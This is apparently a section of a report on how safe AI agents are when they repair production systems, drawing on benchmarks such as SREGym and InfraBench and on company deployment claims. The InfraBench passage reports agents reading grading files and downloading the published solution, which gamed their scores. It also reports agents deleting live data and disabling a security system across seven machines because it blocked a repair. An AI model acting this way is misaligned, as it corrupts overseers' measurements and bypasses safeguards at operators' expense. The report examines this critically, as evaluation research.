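Production records show only what happened to the fixes that ran. To learn whether a blocked fix would have done harm, someone has to try it in a copy of the system, as Dai and colleagues did with every action in their experiment.

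A convincing test would also compare the agent with people on similar incidents, ideally by assigning the incidents at random. Operators tend to give agents the routine faults first, so an agent can have a better record than the on-call engineers just because its incidents were easier.

### SREGym

SREGym, a set of 90 problems from Clark and colleagues, is one of the most realistic public tests of automated repair. Each problem runs a live application on Kubernetes with simulated user traffic. The agent has 30 minutes and can read metrics, logs and traces and run any Kubernetes command.

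SREGym tests agents on faults that include wrong network ports, missing settings, buggy code, failing operating-system calls and corrupt disk sectors. Many older tests use tools that imitate symptoms, such as dropped packets, so the only real remedy is to stop the tool, which an agent can sometimes find and switch off. SREGym introduces actual defects and hides the software that introduces them.

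Some SREGym problems combine several events. In one, a hotel-booking application has a connection timeout of only 50 milliseconds and retries each failed call up to 30 times. SREGym sends it 3,000 requests a second, then briefly overloads the processors. Requests time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the disturbance has ended, which engineers call a metastable failure.

Clark and colleagues ran every agent with and without background noise. The noise consists of two random disturbances every five minutes, such as a restart of an unrelated replica or some lost packets. Each disturbance lasts two minutes and clears by itself. The agent has to distinguish these disturbances from the fault it should repair.

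SREGym judges a repair by checking that the planted fault is gone and the system is healthy again. It looks at the share of user requests that succeed, the application's processes and the state of the cluster, so an agent can't pass just by clearing an alert. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed. The last two columns cover 13 problems of types missing from earlier benchmarks.

| Agent and model | All 90, no noise | All 90, noise | 13 new kinds, no noise | 13 new kinds, noise |
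|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 30.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 76.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.2% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 12.8% | 23.1% |

There were only 39 runs, three for each of 13 problems, so some of the differences in the last two columns may be due to chance. Still, most of the agents did much worse on the unfamiliar failures. Claude Code was an exception, but without noise it both diagnosed and ended the failure in only 28.2% of its runs on those 13 problems, so it often ended the failure without diagnosing it correctly.

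None of the main agents identified the corrupt disk as the cause in nine runs without noise, three per agent. They attributed the problem to the application dropping connections or handling errors badly. On a real system, a repair based on that diagnosis would change working software and leave the failing disk in place.

### Whether SREGym detects collateral damage

SREGym detects some collateral damage but doesn't count it separately. A repair that leaves users' requests failing should fail the health check, but the run is then counted as an unsuccessful repair, the same as one in which the agent changed nothing. Clark and colleagues report success rates, times and the amount of text the models processed, but no rate of harm. Their results therefore don't show whether the best agent did any damage in the 21.5% of runs it failed, or how serious it was.

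A successful run can also include damage. The health check comes after the agent says it has finished, so a service that fails for five minutes during the repair and then recovers may not affect the score. Unnecessary changes can also go undetected. In one problem, the front end of a shop lacked a setting, but STRATUS focused on a low memory limit on another service. Clark and colleagues describe agents raising such a limit, which doesn't help. An agent that did this and then found and fixed the real fault could pass with the unnecessary change still in place.

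They also report no results for human engineers. They didn't test their plausible claim that a person would consider several explanations at once instead of seizing on the first, as the agents did.

### Later results

Companies have since used SREGym to test newer models. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, tested its Scout 1.0 model on the benchmark in October 2026. Sugue (2026) reports in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* that the company called one version competitive with leading models at half their cost or less. The company's claim is relative and doesn't include a success rate. Scout's job is to investigate alerts before an engineer starts work. Clark and colleagues say that Devin Oncall, an agent that answers pages and escalates when necessary, also uses the benchmark, but they give no score for it.

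Other recent tests also stop at diagnosis. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench* describes 1,079 expert-validated incidents. The best models named the right cause in 25% of them, and models gave an implausible cause in up to 40%. Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model* (2026) reports that training raised a model's success rate per investigation from 6.9% to 38.8% on difficult production alerts. Traversal and ResolveAI both sell investigation tools. These results are well below the 72.6% that Claude Code reached for diagnosis in SREGym, probably because the incidents were harder. None of these figures measures how often a fix based on a wrong diagnosis would do harm.

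### What InfraBench adds

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely the state in which agents leave a system. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, such as recovering a database or repairing a storage cluster, with three attempts at each task. The strongest combination, Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5, completed 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly.

After each attempt, software checked the system for several obligations:

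| Obligation | Example | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The service works again | 91.5% |
| Durability | The repair survives a restart | 80.9% |
| Cleanup | No leftover settings or open incident record | 38.9% |

A test that ended once the service worked would have missed most of these failures. The cleanup figure comes from only two of the 12 tasks, so it shows that agents can neglect cleanup but not how often they generally do. In one of those tasks, only 1 of 54 checks passed, because nearly every agent left the incident marked as open.

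That task reproduces a real incident at a university computing centre. A rebuilt server no longer matched the identity recorded in a shared registry, so users couldn't fetch their data. Some agents corrected the identity but made a neighbouring server unreachable. InfraBench credited them with the repair and recorded the damage to the other server separately. SREGym's single verdict doesn't show this kind of collateral damage separately.

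For InfraBench's audit of risky commands, a language model reviewed 16,511 commands that agents had run, and Gao and colleagues kept 27 flags, or 0.16% of the commands. Of these flags, 22 were for attempts to look at the test's own grading files. One agent ran the grading script and another downloaded the published solution, so some of the scores are probably too high.

The other five flags were for dangerous repair commands. Agents deleted live data from one copy of a database, wiped a machine to force it to rejoin its cluster, and turned off a security system across seven machines because one of its rules blocked the repair. If each of the five commands came from a different attempt, about 1% of the 515 recorded attempts contained a dangerous command.

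The true rate is probably higher. In one task, agents had to recover data from a write-ahead log, which holds recent changes not yet merged into the main database file. Just opening the database can make it process the log and discard the evidence needed for recovery. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once, but the audit kept only three flags for destructive file operations. An auditor looking for dangerous commands can easily miss one that appears only to open a file. Gao and colleagues warn that their counts are not a calibrated risk rate and that an absence of flags doesn't mean an agent is safe.

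### Grades of evidence

In their November 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues classified 22 systems by what they could do and graded the evidence for each by where the system was tested. The table takes the grade for STRATUS and the Narya and Nissist examples from the survey. The other examples are work described in this and earlier sections, graded using the survey's definitions.

| Grade | Evidence | What it can show | Examples |
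|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | An untested design | The idea is worth trying | Google's L4, full autonomy |
| E1 | Constructed data or injected faults | How methods compare in a test | GuardedAct, Dai and colleagues' method, STRATUS, SREGym, InfraBench |
| E2 | Past production incidents, replayed | How a method copes with realistic cases, with hindsight | Google's nightly tests, Datadog's tests on old alerts |
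| E3 | A deployment or a study with users | People use it | Nissist, Google's AI Operator, Atlassian's security updates |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production | Effects on recovery and harm | Narya |

A grade applies only to the part that somebody tested. If a company uses an agent's data collector in production but tests its diagnoses on old incidents, the diagnoses get an E2.

Only 2 of the 22 systems, STRATUS and Nissist, could make changes. Nissist carries out steps from troubleshooting guides when it has a tool for them and passes the rest to an engineer. The evidence for it comes from a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. Neither system has E4 evidence. Twelve of the 22 systems have some E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation.

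The only E4 result in the survey by Zhao and colleagues was for Narya, which is not among the 22 language-model systems. Narya predicts failures and takes preventive action, and its developers measured the results over fifteen months of production. Zhao and colleagues attribute this strong evidence to Narya's narrow range of actions and safety conditions. A company can test a few well-understood actions in a controlled trial much more easily than it can test an agent that could take any action.

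The main experiments on safety checks in this report are all grade E1. GuardedAct's 5.2% collateral damage and Dai and colleagues' 11.2% false remediation can be used to compare methods within the same test application. They don't predict how often either method would do harm in production, where the faults, traffic and dependencies differ.

A higher grade doesn't always mean better evidence that a check works. An E1 experiment can isolate a check's effect by running the same faults with and without it. A company that deploys an agent gets an E3 even if it keeps no record of harm. Remediation agents still lack E4 trials, which would combine the two kinds of evidence.

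### Google's time savings

Google has reported two reductions in time to mitigate, the time it takes to restore service. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI-written hypotheses about the cause of an incident reduced this time by 10%. A separate system, which assembles a dashboard of relevant evidence for each incident, reduced it by roughly 44% for the incidents the system supports.

Both systems only help people diagnose faults, and a person still approves and carries out the repair. Their results are evidence that AI can shorten outages, but not evidence of whether an agent's repairs are safe.

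The 10% figure is better supported than the 44% because it comes from an A/B test, which compares incidents with and without the aid. It would come close to an E4 if Google had also reported adverse effects, such as engineers following a wrong hypothesis. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe a similar test for the 44%. The dashboards rely on more than a hundred specialised troubleshooting programs written by product teams, presumably for faults they already understood.

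The record of Krafton, a games company, shows why a comparison group matters. Its average repair time fell by four fifths, which its engineer credits mainly to better organisation. Over the same period, according to TechTarget, average detection time fell from 8.8 minutes to 1.6, and incidents fell from 107 in 2024 to 24 in roughly the first five months of 2026. Several things changed at once, and the remaining incidents may differ in kind from the earlier ones. If Krafton had introduced an autonomous repair agent during those years, people could easily have credited it with the faster repairs.

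Google's evidence on autonomous repair is more limited. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on "thousands of incidents", but they don't say how many of its fixes ran without approval, how many failed or how many did harm. They describe one case in which it misdiagnosed a fault and failed to mitigate it.

Google compares the agent's fixes with the ones its engineers chose. This is a useful test of competence, but it can't replace counting the fixes that cause harm, because the engineers' fix may have done damage and a different one may have been just as good.

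Google could run a better test using the incidents it already handles. For minor faults, it could randomly choose whether AI Operator acts alone or waits for an engineer's approval, then compare outage time and damage in the two groups. This would also measure the effect of the approval step.

### No critical incidents, out of how many?

The boldest production claims come from Microsoft. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026) describes agents that repair faults in a cloud provider's network, including routers, switches and firewalls. Separate agents classify the incident, plan the repair, carry it out and verify the result. Before each action, the system works out which customers a failure would affect and whether enough spare equipment is available. If the repair fails its checks, the system reverses it.

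Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of incidents whose type is well understood, about a hundred times faster than people did. Fewer than 5% of the agents' actions were unnecessary, and no unnecessary action affected customers. Malik also reports "zero critical incidents".

These results are encouraging, but Malik doesn't state how many incidents the agents handled or how many actions they took during the "multiple months" of deployment. Zero critical incidents would be weak evidence of safety if the agents took 50 actions, but very strong evidence if they took 50,000. The paper also doesn't define a critical incident.

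The 90% success rate also depends on which incidents the agents handle unsupervised. If they fail too often at one kind of incident, the system automatically lowers their autonomy for that kind. This safeguard is sensible, but it excludes the kinds of incident they often fail at from the success rate. It also complicates the speed comparison, because people may have handled harder cases.

The system automatically reversed a small percentage of attempted repairs, so some evidently did not go as planned. All the reversals finished within their time limits, but Malik doesn't report what happened to traffic before they finished.

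Customers seem willing to delegate some changes to AI before they have data on how well it works. TechTarget's *DASH 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 400 people in which 86% were comfortable with AI making low-risk configuration changes alone. It also says that, as of June 2026, nobody outside Datadog had data on the quality of its new agents' fixes or on how often the agents finished without help.

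### How many harmless fixes are enough?

The rule of three, which also sets the size of a canary release, gives a rough answer at 95% confidence:

| Fixes in a row without harm | Harm rate that this rules out | Time needed at 10 fixes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 10 days |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 100 days |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 300 days |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | About 8 years |

An operator needs about 3,000 fixes, all without harm, to rule out a harm rate above 1 in 1,000. If one fix does harm, the operator needs about 4,700 in total to rule out the same rate.

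This assumes that somebody would notice the harm. If monitoring detects only half of harmful fixes, the operator needs 6,000 fixes without detected harm. Monitoring may detect a far smaller share of silent damage, such as wrong prices in a database.

The fixes also have to be independent to count as separate evidence. In Azure's leap-day outage, automation made the same wrong repair on many servers because the servers all shared one bug. 3,000 successful restarts during a single memory leak are closer to one piece of evidence than to 3,000, and they provide little evidence about rollbacks. An operator should count incidents rather than individual fixes, and keep a separate count for each type of fix.

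Past fixes are weaker evidence about a new model, because it may make different mistakes. At 10 fixes a day, 3,000 fixes take 300 days, and many operators will have changed models by then. Evidence about the surrounding controls stays valid longer. For example, a gate that limits restarts to five replicas at a time applies that limit whichever model makes the request.

Showing that an agent is safer than engineers takes a larger trial. Suppose 2% of engineers' fixes and 1% of the agent's fixes do harm. By the formula used earlier for canary releases, a trial would need about 2,300 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.2% and 0.1%, it would need about 23,500 in each.

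A company the size of Google or Microsoft could collect that many incidents. A shop whose checkout fails once a month would need 250 years to reach even 3,000. Its operator has to rely on limits on the damage a bad fix can do and on records from larger companies, which would need to publish their counts of actions and harms.
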